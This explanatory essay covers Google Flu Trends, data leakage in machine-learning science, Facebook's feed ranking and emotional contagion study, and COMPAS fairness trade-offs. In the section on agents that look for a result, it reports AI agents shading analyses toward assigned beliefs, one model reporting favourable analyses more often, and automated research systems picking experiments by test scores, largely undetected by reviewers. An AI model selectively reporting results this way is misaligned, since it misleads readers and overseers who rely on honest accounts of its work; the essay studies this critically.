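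In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries, most of them containing "flu". The new model followed the autumn wave well at the national level, but its later estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the winter of 2012–13 it estimated that flu peaked nationally at 10.6% of doctor visits, while the official figure was 6.1%.

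Changes to Google's own search service are a more likely cause of the model's errors than alarming news coverage, which many people blamed. The coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu that winter, but that cannot explain errors that had started more than a year earlier. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Someone with an ordinary cold could now follow a suggestion about flu, and the model could count that search as a sign of flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors, as we would expect if this were happening. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and outsiders could not confirm or rule out the explanation because Google kept the model's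 list of queries secret.

### What the search data could add

For much of this period, people would have done better to ignore Google and use official figures that were three weeks old. Combining the two worked better still. In weeks that none of the models had been fitted to, the average error was 0.486 for Google's model, 0.311 for a model based on older official figures, and 0.232 for a model that used both. The searches therefore contained information that the official reports lacked, enough to cut the error by a quarter. The combined model also corrected for Google's recent errors, since estimates that were too high one week would probably be too high the next.

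This result supports the Google researchers' modest claim and counts against Anderson's. The search data were useful as long as somebody kept collecting reports from doctors. Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015.

### Who bears the errors

Ginsberg and colleagues hoped that health officials would use early estimates to investigate outbreaks and provide extra vaccine. If an official relies on an estimate that is thirty times too low, patients may arrive at an unprepared hospital. If the estimate is too high, a city may receive vaccine that another city needs more. These errors harm people other than the engineers who built the model, so inconclusive evidence is an ethical concern as well as a statistical one.

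The harm from Google Flu Trends seems to have been mostly potential, because American health departments kept their own surveillance. Olson and colleagues pointed out that Google had set up the service only where good surveillance already existed. Countries without it would have been least able to notice the service's mistakes, even though they stood to gain the most from using it.

A wrong prediction is not in itself a moral failing, so it is fairer to ask whether the makers tested the model in the conditions where people would rely on it, warned users of its limits, and let others check it. Google gave clear warnings in its paper, but it had no pandemic to test the model on, and it made outside checking much harder by keeping the queries secret.

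A more recent case involves predictions about individual patients. Exame's *Modelos de IA para doenças podem ter sido treinados com dados incertos* (2026) describes work led by Adrian Barnett of the Queensland University of Technology on two public datasets that researchers use to predict strokes and diabetes. The stroke data had no missing entries, which is very unusual in real medical records, and someone may have fabricated part of the data. Barnett's team found 124 studies that had used at least one of the datasets, and at least two of the resulting models had reached hospitals. Nobody has confirmed a wrong diagnosis, but a patient could not know that a risk score came from data of unknown origin.

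### Data leakage

Researchers normally test a model on data they kept out of its training. Data leakage happens when the test gives the model an advantage it would not have in real use, so its score comes out too high. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers.

Leakage can occur when images of the same patient are in both the training and the test data. The model can then recognise the patient instead of the disease. In one study, the model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether people were taking drugs for it. Leakage can also come from training a model on events that happened after the ones it has to predict.

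Kapoor and Narayanan looked most closely at civil war prediction, where several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models far outperformed older statistical methods. Every such paper they reviewed had leakage. Once they corrected it, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that works much like Google's flu equation.

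By May 2024, Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. It includes only papers in which someone looked for errors and found them, so it does not show how common leakage is overall. For brain imaging, *scicode-lint* (2026), a paper about software that looks for such mistakes, cites a 2025 finding that 45% of the MRI studies in one meta-analysis had procedures consistent with leakage.

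Some kinds of leakage distort test results much more than others. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter*, deliberately introduced different kinds into tests on 2,047 datasets and measured the effect on AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Rescaling the data before splitting off the test set, a mistake that textbooks warn about, changed the AUC by at most 0.005. Trying several models and reporting the one with the best test score raised it by 0.040 on average. Training the same model ten times with different random starting numbers and keeping the best result raised it by 0.045.

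Those ten versions differ only by chance, so choosing the best of them repeats the flu model's problem on a small scale. The effect disappeared in datasets of about 5,000 rows or more. Roth studied only data in tables, and images or text may behave differently. Still, a gain of 0.04 could be enough to make a medical model appear to meet a hospital's minimum standard when it does not.

### Agents that look for a result

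Google needed hundreds of machines to try 450 million models, but an AI agent now lets anyone with a dataset try many analyses and write up the best one. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Spick, 2025) searched for papers that linked one factor to one disease using a large American health survey. It found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 by early October. The papers did not correct for the false discoveries that come from testing so many pairs. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that AI tools helped produce them.

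Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested how far an agent's conclusions depend on what it has been told to believe. They gave agents the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. In the instructions, they described half the agents as favourable to immigration and half as opposed to it, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report.

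The two groups' results were almost identical at first but later diverged. When an early result suggested that immigration reduced support for welfare, an agent opposed to immigration took it as evidence, while an agent in favour of immigration attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Both responses are defensible. The final gap between the groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any real effect.

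Reviewers could not reliably catch this. Across four such questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and at least two of three human experts found none in 78% of a sample. An analysis cost about $1.68, so for about $168 someone could commission 100 of them, based on 10,000 models, and publish the one they liked. Miao and colleagues propose running many agents on the same question and reporting how extreme the published result is among all their results.

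Agents can also favour striking results without being given a belief. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes a test with data from a 1994 economics paper by David Card and Alan Krueger. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked statistically favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently kept to the same analysis. GPT-6.1-Sol was partly following its instructions, which asked for the most statistically compelling result. Some agents tried to correct for having run many tests, but this did not solve the problem because the data they had seen influenced which tests they counted.

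Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found a similar fault in two systems that carry out research and write the paper themselves. Both used test scores to decide which experiments to report, though neither trained on the test data. An AI auditor that read only the finished papers detected such faults with 51% accuracy, which is about chance. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%. Journals could ask for both, which would mean little extra work for honest researchers.

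### Storms and proofs

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) contrasts these agents with coding agents, which can run a program to see whether it works. An agent that analyses a fixed dataset has no direct access to an experiment that could prove it wrong. AI has done best in science where such a test exists.

When a forecaster states where a hurricane will be in five days, anyone can measure the error five days later. The forecast is recorded beforehand, so nobody can quietly drop the bad ones. Google DeepMind's hurricane model was trained on past weather, and its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026). In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry reported that up to 6 September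 the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. Part of one season is a small sample, but the center already ranks the model among its best tools.

Mathematicians can apply an even stricter test by having a computer check each line of any proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. A proof checker catches such mistakes, but only about 45% of the papers came with code for one, according to the Xena Project (November 2026).

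Unlike a forecast, a proof also contains reasons, though people may need time to understand them. When an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, the proof came with a Lean certificate. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it.

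The hurricane model also predicts storms without explaining them, so a lack of explanation cannot be why Google Flu Trends failed. Google could check its estimates against new CDC figures every week, but the errors continued uncorrected for two years. Hurricane forecasters compare several models and can rely less on one that does badly. They also have a steadier subject, because a storm's course doesn't depend on what people read about it, whereas people change what they search for and Google kept changing the search engine.

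Each successful system is tested in conditions like those where people will use it, its maker cannot choose the result, and someone acts when it fails. The models with data leakage lacked a fair test, and the agents could choose which result to show. Health officials have a harder problem than forecasters or mathematicians, because pandemics are rare and a flu model can pass weekly checks for years before a pandemic occurs.

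## Facebook's news feed and the ranking of social life

Facebook launched its news feed in 2006, and by 2021 it was ranking posts for more than two billion people. The program behind a social media feed predicts what people will respond to and uses those predictions to choose what they see. It therefore influences the behaviour it predicts, whereas Google's flu estimates did not change who caught flu.

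Most of these choices are trivial on their own, such as whether someone sees a cousin's holiday photos before or after a bread recipe. People worried about the feed because one company made billions of such choices a day, using a rule its users could not see and had not chosen.

### From a thousand posts to a feed

Three Facebook managers described how the feed ranks posts in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021). When a user opens the app, the software gathers the posts that friends, groups and pages have shared since the last visit. It adds older posts the user never saw, and some that friends have since started discussing. This usually produces more than a thousand posts, which a simple model cuts to about 500. Larger models then predict how likely the user is to like each post, comment on it or react in some other way. The software combines these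 predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. Finally, it adjusts the order for variety, so that the user doesn't get several videos in a row.

Arvind Narayanan, one of the two researchers who had catalogued data leakage, pieced together the scoring rule Facebook adopted in 2018 from company statements and leaked documents. As he explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, it was roughly

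score = a × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, each *w* is the weight given to that reaction, and *a* reflects how close the user is to whoever posted. The sum closely resembles the one in Samuel's checkers program, but Samuel's program learned its weights, while Facebook's staff set theirs by hand and had the computer learn the probabilities.

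Suppose a user is equally close to two friends. One posts a photo of a new dog, and the other posts an angry complaint about a local tax. A like has a weight of 1.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment has weight 2 | Score if a comment has weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 30% | 2% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Tax complaint | 10% | 8% | 0.26 | 0.50 |

With the lower weight the dog comes first, and with the higher weight the tax complaint does. The order changes once a comment counts for more than three and a third likes. Neither the posts nor the user's habits have changed, and no amount of data about the user can settle how many likes a comment is worth. Someone at the company has to decide. (Real probabilities are much lower than these. On most platforms, according to Narayanan, people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them.)

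The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that, starting in 2017, Facebook had given emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Its data scientists later found that posts attracting angry faces were unusually likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry face to zero.

### The emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them, to test whether the emotions in friends' posts affect what people write themselves. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University during the study.

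The software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. It withheld some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time the user loaded the feed. Users could still find it on the friend's own page, and private messages were unaffected. Because withholding posts also shortened the feed, each group had a comparison group that lost a similar share of posts at random.

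Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. Posts averaged about 40 words, so the largest effect amounts to one fewer positive word in every 25 posts. People also wrote slightly less when their feeds contained less emotion.

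Kramer and colleagues argued that such effects still matter at Facebook's scale, where they would have added up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. The arithmetic is fair, but many tiny changes need not harm anyone. A strong reaction in a few vulnerable people would be more worrying, and an average cannot rule that out. The study also measured words rather than moods. A person whose friends all seem gloomy may keep quiet about a promotion out of tact, and a program that counts words will score "not happy" as positive.

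### Consent

The dispute that followed was mostly about whether users had consented. The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. In research on people, informed consent normally means participants know a study is taking place, understand roughly what it involves and can refuse. Kashmir Hill reported in *Forbes* that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment.

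Cornell's ethics board had decided that the university's rules did not apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on human research, so neither set of rules covered the study. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, defended the decision to publish but worried that the data collection might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

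Kramer wrote that Facebook had wanted to test the common belief that friends' good news makes people feel left out, and that it had worried friends' negativity might drive people away from the site. He conceded that the paper's benefits might not have justified the anxiety it caused. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer offered a better defence in 2015. She argued that companies change their products all the time without knowing the effects, that few people demand consent for this, and that it is odd to object only when a company compares two versions and finds out which is worse.

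Meyer's argument supports running experiments more strongly than it supports running them in secret. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, altered the feeds of 1,256 people on X, formerly Twitter, who had agreed to take part and installed the software themselves. Afterwards, 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience, so asking permission need not spoil the result. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, cited the ethical concerns and instead observed emotion on Twitter without altering feeds. Without random assignment, however, it is harder to tell whether friends influence one another or are all reacting to the same news.

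That 74% also shows how hard it is for people to detect this kind of influence, even when they have reason to look for it. Newspaper editors influence readers too, but everyone who buys the paper gets the same front page, and a critic can criticize it publicly. Every Facebook user gets a different feed, and someone who stops seeing a friend's posts cannot easily tell whether the friend has stopped posting or the software has ranked the posts too low to be seen.

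Any feed has to favour some posts over others, because people will not read everything their friends post. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Showing the newest posts first would have favoured whoever posted most often. Privacy law gives people some rights over the data behind these choices, but the right to see their data does not let them see how their feed would look under another rule.

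### Engagement and what people value

The other concern is what the ranking aims at. A company may want its users to be satisfied and to keep coming back for years, but it has no good way to measure how a single post contributes to that. It can measure engagement, which is users' moment-to-moment behavior, such as clicking, commenting or watching. Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes engagement as a proxy for those larger goals. The proxy is imperfect because users may regret some of the activity it counts, such as a long argument with a stranger.

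Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading or sexualised preview images became common. It then switched to ranking by predicted viewing time, which an enticing image alone cannot produce. The new measure was better, although people can also watch for longer than they would like.

In 2018, Facebook tried to improve the proxy it used to rank posts. It called the new score "meaningful social interactions" and wanted people to see more from friends and family and less from media companies and brands. In 2019, it found that widely shared posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Narayanan concludes that the change had the opposite of its intended effect, because posts that provoked outrage gained reach. Facebook had treated comments and shares as signs of warm conversation, but hostile conversation produced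 them too. This was a small example of the badly stated goals that Wiener warned about.

Facebook does try to account for what people value, despite the charge that it ignores this. According to Lada and colleagues, it surveys users about whether posts were worth their time and uses the replies when it combines its predictions. This improves on counting clicks, but people answer surveys about very few of the posts they see, so the software still has to rely mostly on their behaviour. Survey answers are also not always more honest than behaviour. For example, someone who claims to want documentaries but watches celebrity gossip every evening may like gossip more than they admit.

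### What ranking adds to a feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then judged the tweets collected for them, in random order.

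The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the comparison tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) People also felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets. The comparison tweets came from accounts the users had chosen to follow, so those choices alone cannot explain the difference.

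Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the newest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The complaint that engagement ranking gives people what they do not want therefore holds for political tweets, at least on Twitter in early 2023, but not for the feed as a whole.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets by the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed that followed people's stated wishes might therefore be calmer but more one-sided. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets mostly avoided this problem. Both versions drew on only about twenty tweets per user, half of which Twitter had already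 picked for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison after Elon Musk had bought the company and renamed it X. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, they collected the first 100 posts that participants would see under X's two settings, ranked and chronological, in the summer of 2023. The ranked feed showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed, and posts from political activists 27% more often. It showed conservative posts about 20% more often and liberal posts about 3% more often.

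On Facebook, ranking seemed to have a better effect. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 US election that gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. On both platforms, these users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends.

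Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later questioned the finding about untrustworthy sources in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed around the election, some of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so its comparison group used an unusually cautious feed for part of that time. In separate data from Meta, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the study.

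Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but their paper did not report the emergency changes. According to Courthouse News, the study's independent observer, Michael Wagner, told the journal *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Bagchi and colleagues admit that their measure of untrustworthy news differs from the original one and that the dates do not match exactly. Their criticism shows that Facebook could reduce misinformation when it chose to, and that outsiders cannot properly study a ranking system if its owner can change it during the study without recording when. It does not show that Facebook's normal feed spreads more misinformation than a chronological one.

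### Political attitudes

In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed greatly reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, but after three months Guess and colleagues found no significant change in users' positions on issues, political knowledge or hostility towards the other party. In a companion study, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed more than 20,000 Facebook users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources, which also had no measurable effect on their attitudes.

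These large, careful experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people's politics change from week to week with their feeds. Facebook's emergency changes might have hidden an effect of its ordinary ranking, but this remains a guess because Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues have since given a reason to be careful about the null result. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks, without needing the company's cooperation. Turning the ranking off made no difference to people's political views, as the Facebook researchers had also found, but turning it on shifted some views in a conservative direction. Among users who had previously had a chronological feed, 25% of those moved to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of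 those who stayed. Those who were moved were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Across all the questions about policy and current events, the shift towards conservative positions was a small one, at 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change.

Turning the ranked feed on and turning it off may have different effects because of whom people follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists. Someone who later turns the ranking off still follows those accounts and sees their posts, so an experiment that only turns it off would miss the effect. Another possible explanation is that the 24% of participants who started on the chronological feed respond differently from everyone else. The ranked feed was the default, so most of them had deliberately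 chosen the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits but could not adjust for personality.

If the first explanation is right, a popular remedy is less effective. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. This gives people a choice, but by the time they switch, they may already follow accounts that the ranked feed led them to.

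An experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, changed which political posts volunteers saw on X during the 2024 election campaign. A language model scored posts in their feeds for eight attitudes, including support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties, and flagged those that expressed at least four. For a week, the software moved flagged posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder.

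The researchers estimated that two degrees is about as much as Americans' feelings towards the other party normally change in three years. That comparison overstates the result, because nobody knows whether the effect lasted beyond the day after the experiment. The margin of error was also wide, from almost nothing to about four degrees for people who saw fewer hostile posts. Still, the study is good evidence that hostile posts cause some hostility. The researchers also found no measurable drop in time spent, likes or reposts when the software pushed those posts down, which makes it harder for a platform to argue that it cannot afford to do so.

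These experiments cannot test the broadest fear, that ranked feeds have made whole countries angrier, because each changed the feeds of only a tiny share of a platform's users while everyone else kept writing for the usual ranking. If politicians and journalists have learned to write more aggressively because aggressive posts reach more people, those posts will appear even in a chronological feed. Narayanan cites research suggesting that American politicians became less civil online as uncivil posts got them more attention. It is reasonable to suspect ranking, but nobody has yet measured how much of the change it caused.

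### Well-being and the trials of 2026

Most of the evidence on well-being is about social media as a whole. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) found that students' mental health got worse by a similar amount when Facebook arrived at their colleges. Facebook had no news feed at that time, so the ranking of posts cannot explain how that harm began.

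Researchers who isolated the effects of ranking found that its effects on mood were weak or brief. Piccardi and colleagues asked people how they felt while they were scrolling. People whose feeds showed fewer hostile posts rated their anger about five points lower out of 100 and their sadness nearly four points lower, but the difference had disappeared by the end-of-study survey. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect of X's ranking on well-being after seven weeks. Both studies recruited adults, so neither shows how feeds affect children.

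An American jury considered that question in the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who sued Meta and Google over the harm she said Instagram and YouTube had done to her. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said that being on social media "all day long" as a child had contributed to her depression and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In a verdict that was not unanimous, the Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their products and had failed to warn users of the risks. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reported that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta.

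Meta's share, $4.2 million, is less than it takes in every fifteen minutes, so the case matters mainly as a guide to others like it. American law protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers avoided this protection by attacking design features such as endless feeds, autoplaying videos, and notifications. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, the judge told jurors to disregard the content of the posts Kaley saw. They had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, a lower standard than sole or main cause.

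Meta answered that teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on one app. It pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that it is a video service more like television than a social network, and that she had averaged one minute a day on its endless feed of short videos. The point about short videos has some force, though that feed was only introduced in 2020, when Kaley was already a teenager.

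The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's laws against child exploitation. The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the addiction verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal a few days later.

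The verdict concerned one woman and a set of design features, so it does not establish how often such products harm children. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, though it accepted that some young people come to harm. The verdict is even weaker evidence about ranking, because the jurors did not have to separate its effect from those of autoplay and notifications. Endless scrolling does not depend on ranking either, since Instagram could also offer it with posts in chronological order.

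## COMPAS and the prediction of reoffending

In 1977 French senators wanted to keep American "crime coefficients" out of France. American courts went on using such scores, and by the 2010s judges in many states could consult a prediction of whether a defendant would commit another crime. The best-known score is COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, and the maker of COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same for black and white defendants. Both could support their claims with good evidence because they were using different definitions of fairness.

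### What COMPAS is

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, since renamed equivant, sells it to courts, prisons and probation services. According to ProPublica, the software draws on 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The questions cover matters such as past arrests, schooling and work, but not race.

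The software produces several scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of any new crime and one for violent crime. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A score of 8 means that the defendant ranks in the eighth decile of a comparison group, not that the defendant has an 80% chance of reoffending.

After an arrest, a judge may use such a score when deciding whether to release someone until trial or require bail, a sum of money that the court holds as security. A defendant who cannot pay stays in jail without a conviction and may lose a job or a home. Some judges also consult scores at sentencing, and parole boards use them when deciding whom to release early.

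*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these tools, found that most rely on older statistical methods, although people often call them artificial intelligence. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it is close to a weighted sum, like the score in Samuel's checkers program.

### What ProPublica found

ProPublica's reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom COMPAS had assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they selected the people scored before trial and matched them to later court records. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. They grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide said that supervising agencies took more interest in both than in low scores.

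| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

COMPAS gave a higher-risk score to 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend (44.8%), compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who did not reoffend. Among those who did reoffend, it gave a low score to 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants. Its errors therefore tended to overstate the risk posed by black defendants and understate the risk posed by white defendants.

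The score was not very accurate for either group. Its predictions were correct for 65% of all defendants in the data behind the table, while predicting that no one would reoffend would have been correct for 55%. Only 20% of the people predicted to commit a violent crime were arrested for one.

ProPublica also compared defendants of the same age and sex, with similar records and the same later behaviour, and found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. This finding is less secure. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tried to reconstruct part of the formula and concluded that ProPublica had misjudged how COMPAS used age. They also concluded that, once they allowed for this, the score did not necessarily depend on race. Age was the strongest predictor of a higher score in ProPublica's analysis,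 and black defendants in the data tended to be younger.

The data also contained a mistake. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that the reporters had applied their two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to people who did. They therefore kept too many reoffenders, which made reoffending look more common than it was. The mistake hardly affects the comparison of error rates, because each rate is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders.

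### The reply

Northpointe's researchers looked at the same people but calculated what share of those with a higher-risk score reoffended. A judge doesn't know who will reoffend and wants to know how likely it is, given the score. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. The company argued that the score was fair because it meant about the same for both groups. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, who did not work for the company, reached a similar conclusion after checking the whole range of scores.

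Statisticians call a score calibrated if people with the same score reoffend equally often whatever their group. Predictive parity requires that people scoring above a threshold, taken together, reoffend equally often in each group. ProPublica had instead tested error rate balance, which requires the program to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these standards conflict. The proof is one line of algebra:

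FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a higher-risk score who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders with a low score, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score.

The equation can be derived by counting. In a group of 1,000 people, 1,000 × *p* reoffend, and the program flags a share of 1−FNR of them. For each person it flags correctly, it also flags (1−PPV)/PPV people who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is the number of these false alarms divided by the 1,000 × (1−*p*) people who do not reoffend.

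Suppose 50% of one group and 30% of another reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people the program flags reoffend, and it misses 40% of reoffenders.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and have a higher-risk score | 300 | 180 |
| Don't reoffend but have a higher-risk score | 200 | 120 |
| Don't reoffend in total | 500 | 700 |
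| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

The program is equally reliable in both groups by Northpointe's measure, yet a person in the first group who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a higher-risk score. In Broward County the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some kind of gap was inevitable. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of black reoffenders to lower the false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants while keeping predictive parity.

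### A more general proof

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, without assuming any threshold. A score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The conditions are that the score is calibrated in each group, that non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that reoffenders do too.

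Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*. If non-reoffenders average *x* and reoffenders average *y*, then

p = p × y + (1−p) × x, and so x = p/(1−p) × (1−y)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the second equation can hold for both groups only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Every non-reoffender then has a score of 0 and every reoffender a score of 1, so the prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal.

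Both proofs also apply to predictions made by people. A judge whose hunches were equally reliable for both groups would produce the same kind of gap, though there would be no table showing it. The proofs don't fix the size of the gap, which also depends on how accurate the predictions are. If 90% of the people the program flagged reoffended, and it missed only 10% of reoffenders, the false positive rates in the example would be 10% and about 4%. Much of the unfairness in Broward County therefore came from COMPAS's poor predictions.

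### Which measure should count

Calibration lets a judge interpret a score the same way for defendants of any race. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for white defendants and a 45% risk for black defendants, a judge who treated every 7 alike would be too harsh on black defendants. A court that wanted equal error rates would usually need a different threshold for each race, so it might release one person and jail another who was no more dangerous.

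Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues have raised another problem with comparing false positive rates. Suppose police also arrest 500 people from the first group in the example for trivial offences, all 500 have low scores, and none reoffends. The group's false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%, although the scores of everyone originally in the group stay the same.

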